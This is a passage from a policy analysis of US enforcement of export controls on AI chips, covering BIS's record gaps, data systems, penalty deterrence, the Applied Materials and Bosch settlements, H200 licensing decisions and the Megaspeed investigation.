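In the earlier example, an American company sells 100 servers to a Malaysian distributor for a named data center in Johor. If the company builds the servers in the United States and ships them under current license rules, and everyone behaves honestly, each one leaves the following trail.

| Event | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds the server | Serial numbers of the server and its chips | The company |
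| The company applies for a license | Distributor, data center, quantity, intended use | BIS |
| The server leaves the United States | Export declaration | Census, Customs and BIS |
| The server arrives in Malaysia | Import declaration | Malaysian customs |
| **Routine official records stop here** | | |
| The distributor delivers the server | Invoice and delivery note | The distributor and the data center |
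| The data center installs the server | Inventory entry | The data center |
| A customer rents time on the server | Account details and usage logs | The cloud company |

BIS has two of these seven records without asking anyone. It can get the serial numbers from the American company and may get the import declaration from Malaysia. Private firms abroad hold the last three, the ones that would show whether the server reached its declared destination and who used it.

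If the distributor had sent the server on to Shenzhen, the first four records would be identical, and BIS analysts would see nothing wrong in them. The onward shipment might generate a Malaysian export declaration, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required exporters to give 30 days' notice before shipping American AI chips out of the country. That rule creates a record only if the exporter gives notice, though Malaysian officials can charge exporters who don't.

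If a Taiwanese factory had built the server, BIS would also lack the export declaration. It would have the license, but no routine way of knowing whether anybody had used it unless the license required reporting. BIS therefore has about as little information on goods built abroad as Borman says it had on all goods before Bush's second term.

An end-use check can re-establish where chips are, at least on the day of the visit. But in mid-2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. BIS has since sent more people abroad.

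Checks are limited by host governments' permission as well as by the number of officers. In October 2022 BIS began putting foreign companies on a warning list, called the Unverified List, if their government had not scheduled a requested check within 60 days. After 120 days it would nominate them for the Entity List. China's Commerce Ministry responded by scheduling far more visits, and BIS reported completing 116 checks on 99 Chinese organizations in fiscal 2023. BIS achieved this without new software or budget, by making Chinese companies' continued access to American goods depend on letting inspectors in.

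American authorities have also secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might be headed for China, Reuters reported in August 2025. People in the supply chain told Reuters about trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The technique is decades old, and agents had earlier used it on controlled goods such as aircraft parts.

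A tracker fills the gap in the table because it keeps reporting after the import declaration. It can also supply evidence for a prosecution that a customs form cannot. But Reuters's sources said officials used trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation. Trackers used this way can confirm a suspicion, but they give BIS no information about the far larger number of servers that nobody suspects.

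### Asking the whole industry

Tracing a single server takes investigative work. Officials have also tried to map the whole semiconductor industry, which could help enforcement by showing what normal trade looks like and making abnormal orders easier to spot.

The best-known attempt was a voluntary questionnaire for chipmakers and their customers, which the Commerce Department published in September 2021, when a chip shortage was closing car factories. The questionnaire, which was unrelated to smuggling, asked producers about their output, inventories and backlogs, and about the three largest customers for each product. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hinted that she might compel answers if companies did not volunteer them.

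More than 150 organizations responded, including nearly every large chipmaker. The department reported in January 2022 that the typical chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and that the main bottleneck was factory capacity for older types of chip. The responses helped the government understand the shortage, but they were much less useful for finding out who bought what. TSMC said that it had disclosed no customer-specific information, and the department had no easy way to compel it to. Even full answers would have identified only the chipmakers' direct customers, and chips are resold several times before they reach a data center.

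BIS can also require companies to answer surveys under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information about the industrial base and makes it a crime to refuse. In 2024, BIS used this power to ask American companies in several industries where they got their older, simpler chips. Raimondo said that December that two thirds of American products using chips contained Chinese ones. Half of the companies surveyed, including some defense suppliers, did not know where their chips came from.

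That last result is discouraging for tracing chips by survey. The companies had to answer and had little reason to lie, but many had never collected the information. Tracing an old one-dollar chip back to its factory is harder than keeping track of an AI server worth several hundred thousand dollars, but requiring companies to answer helps only if they have kept the relevant records.

Mandatory surveys have other limits. They bind only people within American jurisdiction, so the distributor in Johor could ignore one. They are also slow. BIS wrote in its 2025 budget request that such a study usually takes 24 to 36 months from designing the questions to the final report, and that is a large part of an AI chip's useful life. In the same request, BIS proposed cutting $3.9 million from the contracts that support the surveys, because Congress had capped federal spending, and moving toward smaller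 and cheaper studies.

BIS came close to using the same law to create something more like a register of AI computing. An executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, with its location and total computing power. BIS asked for $5.6 million and three positions to help carry this out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the reporting rule. The register would have recorded where computing power was, the information missing from the Johor example, but its legal reach over foreign owners would have been limited.

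### Search engines and spreadsheets

Besides lacking records, BIS has had trouble using the ones it holds. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022) is the fullest account of this problem and the source of the often-repeated claim that BIS analysts work mainly with Google and Excel.

CSIS interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials, executives at companies that BIS regulates, and technology experts. They said a trade database with tens of billions of records crashed so often that the same search, run twice in a row, could return different results. Analysts who wanted to study part of the data generally had to download it into outdated versions of Excel. Intelligence officials and others told CSIS that the old systems made it hard to share information with BIS. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers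 spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it.

CSIS proposed that BIS copy what banks and other agencies already did. BIS would buy large collections of foreign company and trade records and convert them into a common format. Software would then work out which entries refer to the same person or firm, despite different spellings and languages, and store the connections as a network. An analyst who looked up a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe would see at once that it shared a telephone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. The software would flag the match for a person to interpret. The software could also warn BIS when a Chinese company acquired a foreign firm that already had a license.

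Former officials told CSIS that a Russian or Chinese military buyer could set up a front company in days, while the government might take years to expose it. Assembling the evidence to put a company on the Entity List took weeks or months, and one former official thought that "thousands of entities" belonged on the list but were missing for lack of analysis. Exporters rely on that list, so if it is out of date, even a company with an excellent compliance department will approve a sale to a front company.

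CSIS put the cost at $25 million a year for five years and predicted that analysts could become five to ten times as productive. Its diagnosis is more convincing than this prediction, because many people with different interests described the same failures and BIS has since said similar things about its own systems. Nobody has tested the productivity estimate at BIS. If analysts went from spending a fifth of their time on analysis to four fifths, they would do four times as much, so the rest of the gain would have to come from faster analysis. One of the report's two funders, Accrete AI, sells analytic software to the government.

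### What has changed since 2022

Borman said in 2025 that BIS had made a "significant step up" in its use of advanced data analytics under President Biden, but that "so much more" was needed. He was a senior official there throughout Biden's presidency, so he knew the tools but was also judging his own agency. So BIS analysts now have more than a search engine. Borman did not name the tools, and BIS has some reason to keep quiet about them. In 2022, officials asked CSIS not to publish details of the data they used, because foreign procurement networks had changed their behavior after earlier disclosures.

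More is public about the systems in which BIS keeps its own files, and it is less encouraging. Exporters submit license applications through a system that dates from 2006, and agents manage their investigations in one from 2008. BIS wrote in its 2025 budget request that it had moved both to the cloud and patched them several times, but that they were "buckling" under the workload. License applications had risen from 14,966 in 2006 to 38,398 in 2023. (BIS called this an increase of over 250 percent. It is 157 percent, which is still a lot for software of that age.)

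BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin replacing the two systems. In the same request, it proposed to offset rising costs by cutting almost $5.3 million from IT and telecommunications contracts and delaying other improvements. It also asked for some money for data tools under other headings, including contractors to code the parties to each license application so that software could check them against watch lists. But Congress kept the bureau's total budget flat that year.

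GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS was improving its systems incrementally, as resources allowed, but that information about a single license application was spread over several systems. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified one that belongs to Defense. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are and stores them on a separate classified website that few people at the other departments can access. Energy officials said they did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Officials at the reviewing departments had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the formal dispute process, which would require BIS to share what it knew.

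In these cases the government already had the information, but the officials deciding on the license could not easily see it. Fixing this would require no new power over companies or foreign governments. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to give reviewers better access.

The two budget requests since then are mostly for staff. For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $112 million more, all of it tied to 245 new positions, with no separate line for systems. The enforcement share comes to about $469,000 per position, which would cover more than salaries, so BIS might have spent some of it on software. The bureau wrote that its enforcement side was "working to analyze more efficiently all data available to the U.S. government", repeating a sentence from the previous year's request.

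The 2027 request follows the same pattern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) mentions no program to replace the old systems, and Kessler mentioned none when he defended the request in July. His enforcement chief, Peters, did name advanced analytics among the bureau's priorities in his 2026 testimony, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In May 2026, Banks was still asking BIS which commercial tools it used and who was in charge of modernizing its data.

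Representative Jason Crow introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that calls for BIS to adopt "cutting-edge data fusion", supply-chain mapping tools and more commercial data. A 2026 amendment on the same subject, filed with the House Rules Committee, would authorize $25 million a year through fiscal 2029, the annual sum that CSIS had proposed. The money would come from funds appropriated to BIS, so the amendment does not guarantee any new funding. But $25 million is about 14 percent of the increase the administration wants for the enforcement unit in 2027. If Congress grants most of that increase, BIS could afford the $25 million and still expand enforcement in other ways.

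### Who would read it all

One objection to buying more data is that BIS cannot keep up with the information it has. Its agents already have a backlog of leads, and every new database will produce more. On this view, the bureau should hire people first and buy data once its staff have time to read it.

CSIS largely accepted the point about agents. Its interviewees said that analysts, even with their poor tools, were already identifying more suspicious companies than BIS could inspect. One thought there would be more than enough work for 500 domestic investigators. CSIS therefore recommended another $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure office space, in addition to the $25 million for technology and the specialists to run it. Borman likewise said that BIS needs enough people "who can pull all that together".

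But some leads are better than others, which the objection doesn't take into account. If an agent can investigate 20 leads a year and one in ten is a real violation, the agent finds two violations. If better matching of records lets analysts discard the weakest leads, so that one in four of the rest is real, the same agent finds five. An agency with too few agents has even more reason to want this, because they have no time to spare for investigating innocent distributors. More data would make matters worse only if BIS had no way to rank it, which was roughly the case with its 2022 tools.

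The harder problem for advocates of modernization is that software can search only records that exist. In the Johor example, a good system might have shown on the day of the application that the distributor shared a director with a blacklisted Chinese firm, and BIS could have refused the license. If the distributor had no such connection, the system would have found nothing. After the server cleared Malaysian customs, the system would have had nothing more to search, because the next record was a delivery note in the distributor's office and no rule described so far requires anyone to send BIS a copy.

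## The view that penalties and company compliance are working

BIS may not need a copy of every delivery note if sellers check their own customers because they fear penalties. Tax offices work roughly this way. They audit a small share of returns, and most people pay about what they owe, because cheating is risky and an employer or bank has usually reported the income already. Bank supervisors likewise leave most daily monitoring to the banks' own compliance departments. On this view, 150 investigators can be enough for export controls if the fines are heavy and exporters know about them.

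The administration partly shares this view. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that penalties had been "anemic" before it took office, and that too many companies had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". He said penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double those of 2025. Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" at a BIS conference in March 2025, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' advisories. But Kessler also wants a far larger enforcement unit and Peters wants higher fines, so the officials who run the present system do not consider it adequate.

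### Why sellers might do most of the work

This approach suits the chip industry better than most because only a handful of companies design advanced chips, make them or build the machines that make them, and nearly all have assets or customers in the United States. Their employees also see things that government agents would need a subpoena to see, such as a buyer's repair requests or an order too large for its intended building.

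Penalties can make companies hire people to look for such signs. Bosch added 66 trade compliance employees after it found that it had been selling to Huawei illegally, according to the Department of Justice's (2026) letter declining to prosecute. Those hires, made at no cost to the Treasury, equal almost half the number of criminal investigators BIS had in 2025.

Fines can also influence companies that never paid one. Seagate received a $300 million penalty in April 2023 for unlicensed sales to Huawei. Two months later, a contract chipmaker told a subsidiary of the German company Bosch that it could not pass the chipmaker's products on to Huawei without authorization, and described the Seagate penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). The penalty apparently led the chipmaker to enforce American rules on its own customer, but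 Bosch's illegal sales continued for another 15 months.

BIS can prompt this kind of checking with little effort. In 2025 it told exporters about its new "red flag letters", which alert a company to a possible problem with a transaction and suggest investigating further. A company that ships anyway will struggle to argue later that it acted in good faith.

### What the companies did

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a license to ship them to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. The company applied for licenses and, while it waited, accelerated a plan to send partly built machines from Massachusetts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which finished them and shipped them to SMIC.

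The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) explains that the company was in a hurry because it expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if SMIC bought ion implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether. The company's compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a machine met their checklist for counting as foreign-made. They had based that checklist on the wrong legal test.

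The order does not explain how officials found out. Prosecutors in Massachusetts sent a subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment, and BIS sent others in November 2023 and May 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US continues to investigate Applied Materials for doing business with Chinese entities*. The settlement came in February 2026, almost five years after the first machine reached SMIC. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

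Bosch's case was quicker because Bosch reported itself. The company told BIS and the Justice Department before finishing its own investigation, and settled 21 months after its last illegal sale to Huawei. It was the first company that the Justice Department's National Security Division declined to prosecute under a self-disclosure policy revised in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026).

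| | Applied Materials | Bosch |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Ion implanters | Sensors and automotive software |
| Buyer | SMIC | Huawei |
| Violations | 56, including two attempts | 109 |
| Period | November 2020 to July 2022 | September 2020 to September 2024 |
| Settlement | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Value of goods | $126 million | $72 million |
| Civil penalty | $252 million | $36 million |
| Penalty per dollar of goods | $2.00 | $0.50 |

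The settlements with Cadence and Exyte were also based on what the companies should have noticed or prevented. BIS argued that Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was and had ignored circumstances that called for more checking, according to Miller & Chevalier.

A system that relies on sellers has to punish careless checking as well as deliberate evasion, and BIS is doing so. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called Bosch's penalty significant even after it was reduced, and said it shows how serious the consequences of a non-willful mistake can be. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announcement, Peters called the case a "warning to embrace compliance" and an example of the benefits of self-disclosure.

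### When breaking the rules pays

Whether such fines deter anyone depends on the profit from a violation and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company diverts goods worth *V* and makes a profit of *gV*, so that *g* is the profit per dollar of goods. The government catches it with probability *p*, takes away the profit and imposes the maximum fine of 2*V*. The company's expected gain is

(1 − *p*)*gV* − 2*pV*,

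which is positive whenever *p* is below *g*/(2 + *g*). If the profit is 50 cents on the dollar, diversion pays as long as the chance of detection is below 20 percent. (The figure of one in four given earlier assumed that the seller would keep its profit after paying the fine.) With the fourfold fine in Congressman Self's bill, the formula becomes *g*/(4 + *g*).

| Profit per dollar of goods | Diversion pays below this chance of detection, with a fine of 2*V* | With a fine of 4*V* |
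|---|---|---|
| $0.16 | 7% | 4% |
| $0.50 | 20% | 11% |
| $1.00 | 33% | 20% |

The top row shows Bosch's actual margin. The Justice Department calculated that the company made $11.4 million before tax on its sales to Huawei. At the maximum fine, a detection chance of just over 7 percent would have made those sales unprofitable on average. This is the best quantitative argument that a small agency can enforce the controls, because many manufacturers earn ordinary margins on the controlled goods. Margins on smuggled AI chips are probably much higher, since the controls make the chips scarce in China.

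But Bosch paid less than the maximum. BIS and the Justice Department each credited part of what the other collected, so about $36 million covered both the fine and the forfeited profit. If every violator could expect the same treatment, a company with Bosch's margin would expect to profit from violating the controls unless its chance of getting caught were above 32 percent.

BIS offers the discount to persuade companies to report themselves, but their decision also depends on how likely they are to be caught. A company in Bosch's position that discovered its own violation could report it and pay $36 million, or stay silent and risk losing $156 million, the maximum fine plus the profit. If it thought the chance of discovery was below 23 percent, it would expect silence to cost less. Self-disclosure therefore cannot replace the government's own ability to find violations, though employees and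 suppliers may also report a company, and whistleblower rewards would encourage them to.

The arithmetic leaves out several deterrents. A willful violation can lead to prison, and *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) warns that even companies with no American factory, employees or exports can face criminal liability. Prison threatens managers personally, whereas shareholders bear a company's fine. Managers can also lose their jobs. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the SMIC shipments no longer work at Applied Materials, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

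Losing export privileges could cost a large exporter far more than a fine. Applied Materials paid $252 million, about 1 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2022, while about 90 percent of its revenue came from abroad. Its settlement also includes a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended but can activate if the company fails to pay or to complete two audits. BIS would probably be reluctant to cut off a leading American manufacturer's exports, so the threat is not very credible unless the company openly defies the settlement.

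Delay in collecting penalties benefits the violator. To a company that discounts future money at 8 percent a year, a fine due in five years is about a third smaller than the same fine today. If the company makes 50 cents on the dollar and the government takes five years to collect both the fine and the profit, diversion is profitable on average as long as the chance of detection is below 29 percent. With immediate collection, the threshold would be 20 percent.

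The calculation also assumes that the government can collect the fine. A fine means little to a shell company abroad, but the company loses money if officials seize the goods before delivery. If each seizure costs it the *V* it paid and the profit it expected, smuggling is profitable whenever the chance of seizure is below *g*/(1 + *g*), or 33 percent at the same 50-cent profit. More seizures would therefore reduce the company's expected profit, even though doubling the maximum fine would not.

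### What the totals measure

Kessler's comparison starts from an unusually low year. The 2023 Seagate penalty, still the highest in BIS's history according to Manufacturing Dive, was almost as large as the total for 2025. According to a summary of CSIS research carried by Newsroom America, recent fines are triple their recent average, a large increase but much smaller than the more than 18-fold rise Kessler cited.

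A few companies account for most of the penalty money. Adding Bosch's fine to Sheppard Mullin's total for civil penalties in fiscal 2026 gives about $294 million, of which Applied Materials paid 86 percent. Cadence's $140 million equaled 43 percent of Kessler's total for 2025.

Kessler also used two different measures of 2025 penalties. If $294 million is double the administrative penalties of 2025, those came to about $147 million. The other $177 million in his 2025 total presumably consists of criminal penalties and forfeitures, which he left out of the comparison with 2026.

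The year of a settlement is a poor guide to when the enforcement work took place. Applied Materials received all its known subpoenas between 2022 and 2024, under President Biden. Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023) reported that the company had disclosed the investigation in an October 2022 filing. The low total for 2024 may therefore partly reflect large cases that were still open. Both administrations also had the same statute to enforce. In a speech in late 2024, an enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security called the bureau's powers under it "mighty".

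The administration deserves credit for closing the Applied Materials case with the maximum legal penalty, which companies will notice. But annual penalty totals do not show whether deterrence is working. They can rise because BIS catches a larger share of violators or because there are more violations, and perfect deterrence would result in no penalties at all. Showing that deterrence works would require evidence that companies are breaking the rules less often.

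### Whether the threat reaches smugglers

Fining a manufacturer can indirectly hurt shell companies. If Nvidia and the server makers refuse to deal with new distributors that cannot say who their customers are, a smuggler has to find another seller, pay more or build a more convincing front. Defenders of the current system can reasonably argue that this is more useful than chasing each shell company after it has vanished.

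The fines on Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch don't test this argument, because none of those companies was selling AI chips. Applied Materials and Bosch also knew who their customers were, and Cadence's legal team eventually identified its customer. Once investigators had the companies' records, they could show what the goods were and who had received them. When a server passes through two distributors before it disappears, the manufacturer has no such evidence, and it owes no fine if it had no reason to suspect the second distributor. The threat of a fine gives the manufacturer a strong reason to check its own customer and a weaker one to ask about that customer's customers. The government has brought criminal charges against the smugglers themselves.

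The comparison with taxes and banks also fails for resales. People report wages more fully than cash income because their employers report the wages too, but nobody routinely reports a resale in Johor to BIS. Banks need licenses and must show examiners their books, but no American regulator supervises an electronics distributor in Malaysia. Self-policing is therefore most plausible for makers of chipmaking equipment and design software, which often sell directly to the final user. It is much less plausible for AI servers, which pass through resellers.

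### Higher fines and less guidance

Companies have to understand the rules to police themselves, but CSIS found in September 2026 that government-led training and outreach had slowed while penalties were rising. This makes companies' own compliance programs more important. In November, Powers and experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia proposed four steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable.

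Lawyers who deal with BIS describe a similar change. Timura and Toussaint (2026) write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the bureau used to communicate regularly with industry through extensive outreach and published guidance, but that many of its activities paused or slowed over the following year. Miller & Chevalier mention the staff turnover and the long government shutdown when discussing the drop in public engagement.

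Peters presents outreach as a matter of resources, telling Congress that new money would allow "more outreach to the business community", along with more investigations. Kessler's testimony suggests that distrust is also a factor, since he complained that officials had been "rubber-stamping" licenses and that businesses had not taken the controls seriously. Industry members and BIS staff had described him as skeptical of career officials and business in his first weeks in office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). Officials have some reason to keep their distance from companies, because private advice tends to favor those with good lawyers in Washington, and an exporter may later use it as a defense.

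But fining companies is an expensive way to teach them the rules. Companies outside the United States may not realize that American law covers re-exports and in-country transfers, according to a warning quoted by Kharon, which analyzes sanctions and trade risks. In the Applied Materials and Bosch cases, compliance staff wrongly concluded that about $199 million worth of shipments needed no license.

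Better guidance would probably not have stopped Applied Materials. It had a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about SMIC and was applying for licenses to ship the same kind of machine, so it could have asked whether the Korean route was legal. Faster licensing might have helped more, because the company feared that SMIC would turn to competitors while it waited. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* gives an average processing time of 62 days for 2025, about the same as the year before, though applications to sell to a blacklisted foundry are not typical.

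Bosch is a better example of what guidance could do. In August 2020, days after BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule, Bosch's compliance staff in Germany and the United States were unsure which products it covered. One of them mistook it for the de minimis rule and emailed the sensor subsidiary that it needed no licenses. The subsidiary relied on that email for years, even when suppliers told it otherwise. A clear answer from BIS that month might have prevented most of the 109 violations and would have cost far less than the investigation.

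## The view that political decisions matter more than capacity

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to customers in China. The H200 is much more powerful than the weakened chips Nvidia had designed for that market. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department for a briefing. He warned that the sale "risks undercutting the extraordinary strategic advantage" Trump had won in his first term (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

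Once BIS licensed such a sale, no agent or database could keep the chips out of China. Some critics think this is typical, and that how much American computing power reaches China depends mainly on what leaders restrict, whom they put on the Entity List and which cases they let investigators finish. A larger bureau, in their view, would carry out the same decisions more thoroughly.

Leaders can have legitimate reasons for not restricting chip sales more aggressively. Tom's Hardware noted in December 2025 that aggressive controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and encourage the gray market that enforcement is meant to stop. An official who permits a sale for such reasons is making a policy choice rather than neglecting a duty. But any assessment of the controls based on how many chips China gets has to include the permitted sales.

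### What leaders chose to allow

Policy toward China changed several times in 2025. In April the administration began requiring licenses for the H20, one of Nvidia's weakened chips, and in July it said it would grant them. In September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so that a listed company could no longer buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, BIS could not enforce the rule no matter how many agents it had.

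In January 2026, BIS formalized the H200 decision by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about that capability. Applicants must show, among other things, that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, that the Chinese buyer has adequate security procedures, and that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips. BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips. Later that month, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about the national security implications of Nvidia's dealings with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, in a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2026).

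Case-by-case review lets officials approve nearly every application or almost none without changing the rule. It also gives enforcers new work, since they must check that each buyer meets the security conditions it agreed to, and BIS can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, say that Nvidia helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate these conditions.

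A simple formula shows when licensing decisions matter more than enforcement. Suppose Chinese buyers get *L* chips a year under license, smugglers try to send another *A*, and the government stops a share *s* of the smuggled ones. The number that arrive is

*L* + (1 − *s*)*A*.

More staff and better data raise *s*, while leaders set *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 500,000 and *A* is 200,000. If better enforcement raises *s* from 10 percent to 30 percent, 40,000 fewer chips arrive. Officials could block the same number by refusing 8 percent of the licensed sales. While BIS refused nearly all licenses for such chips, *L* was close to zero and enforcement was almost all that mattered.

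The comparison changes if the smuggled chips are better than the licensed ones. If each smuggled chip did the work of three H200s, stopping 40,000 of them would have the same effect as refusing 120,000 licensed chips, or 24 percent. Legal sales may also reduce *A*, since a buyer who can get an H200 with a license has less reason to pay a smuggler. So enforcement still matters after the January decision, but agents now have to focus on the most advanced chips, where a smuggled shipment does the most damage.

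In 2026 there was a dispute over whether existing rules had already required sellers to get licenses to supply Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. BIS had extended its chip licensing in October 2023 to buyers anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. If the sellers had needed licenses, BIS could fine them for every unlicensed shipment. Otherwise, an agent who traced every server to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia would have found no violation.

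The answer to that question depends on how the bureau's leaders and lawyers read the rule and on what they told companies at the time. Investigators cannot settle it by gathering more facts, since both sides could agree on who owned the data center and what was in it. A seller that had relied on an official's assurance would be a poor target for enforcement even if the assurance was wrong. The November 2026 rule covers some of the same trade in the future, but it cannot determine sellers' obligations for earlier shipments.

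### One department with two jobs

The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports. Its International Trade Administration helps companies find foreign customers, while BIS prohibits some of those sales. In July 2025 Trump told the department to set up a program to promote exports of American AI technology. The commerce secretary is therefore supposed to help American companies sell AI systems in Southeast Asia and also identify which buyers are front companies.

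The conflict can affect decisions without anyone interfering in a case. A company that loses a sale will complain to the secretary the same week, but the harm from a diverted chip is uncertain and may never become public. Trump added a financial interest when he said the government would take 25 percent of the H200 sales. ECRA also requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy before they use export controls, so Congress intended some weighing of commerce against security.

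Lutnick has not always put export promotion ahead of controls. He asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget, and his department imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials, a leading exporter. Other departments also have competing aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, has led trade talks with China. Trump himself announced the H200 decision, so BIS would have faced the same instruction even if it had been outside Commerce, as some people propose.

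Political attention can also speed up enforcement. While senior officials were publicly accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying American AI models, a BIS spokesperson confirmed a formal investigation into whether firms like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, as Schwartz reported in The Information. The investigation may have been a sensible use of agents' time, but with 26 cases per agent, each case that leaders favor probably delays another.

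### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case in which critics say political decisions slowed enforcement. It bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's AI processors and allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarized these findings from a New York Times investigation and noted that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China. Re-exporting the chips to China without a license would have violated the export controls, but renting out time on them in Malaysia generally did not before November 2026.

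The fullest official account is a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. According to the statement, Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told lawmakers that American authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed late that year. The departments say that in May 2025 Commerce investigators requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

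In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. Teter testified under oath that he was certain he had ordered the block in October, but unsure about anything earlier. He recalled that the block followed a visit to a site in Malaysia where Nvidia staff were told they could not open the crates, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). If he is right, Megaspeed remained an eligible customer for about four months after federal agents questioned its chief executive, and the departments gave the wrong date in a statement meant to correct inaccurate reports.

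The following account comes mostly from unnamed officials quoted in the New York Times, as summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc 2026). In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

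In their joint statement, the departments mention neither the emails nor a pause. They say only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check. Both accounts could be accurate, since prosecutors often take over a case that may end in criminal charges and ask other agencies to stand back. The prosecutors here might also have wanted to protect the case from the contact that worried the agents. The order of events is consistent with a company lawyer getting an investigation stopped but does not prove it, and Kessler's reported reply is evidence against it.

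Commerce told reporters it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", while Justice declined to discuss a continuing investigation. Both replies appear in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that marks which events are only alleged. Teter denied claims of intimidation and said he had acted in Nvidia's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

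Singapore was running its own investigation. It asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Singapore's police had helped BIS get into Megaspeed's premises three months before that request. BIS depends on such help, so it could lose access in other cases because of the complaint. But prosecutors sometimes withhold evidence from foreign police to protect a case or an intelligence source, and the US government has not publicly explained what it held back.

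Congress seems to have known little about the case. In October 2025, after the New York Times had written about Megaspeed, Senator Tom Cotton sent Commerce a letter asking it to investigate the company's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties". Commerce had already been investigating for at least nine months.

### November and December 2026

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The relationship overlapped with the investigation, and lawmakers want to know whether it influenced what Nvidia did for Megaspeed. Some American officials suspect that she had links to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify those reports, and Beijing rejects them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*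 (2026). Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

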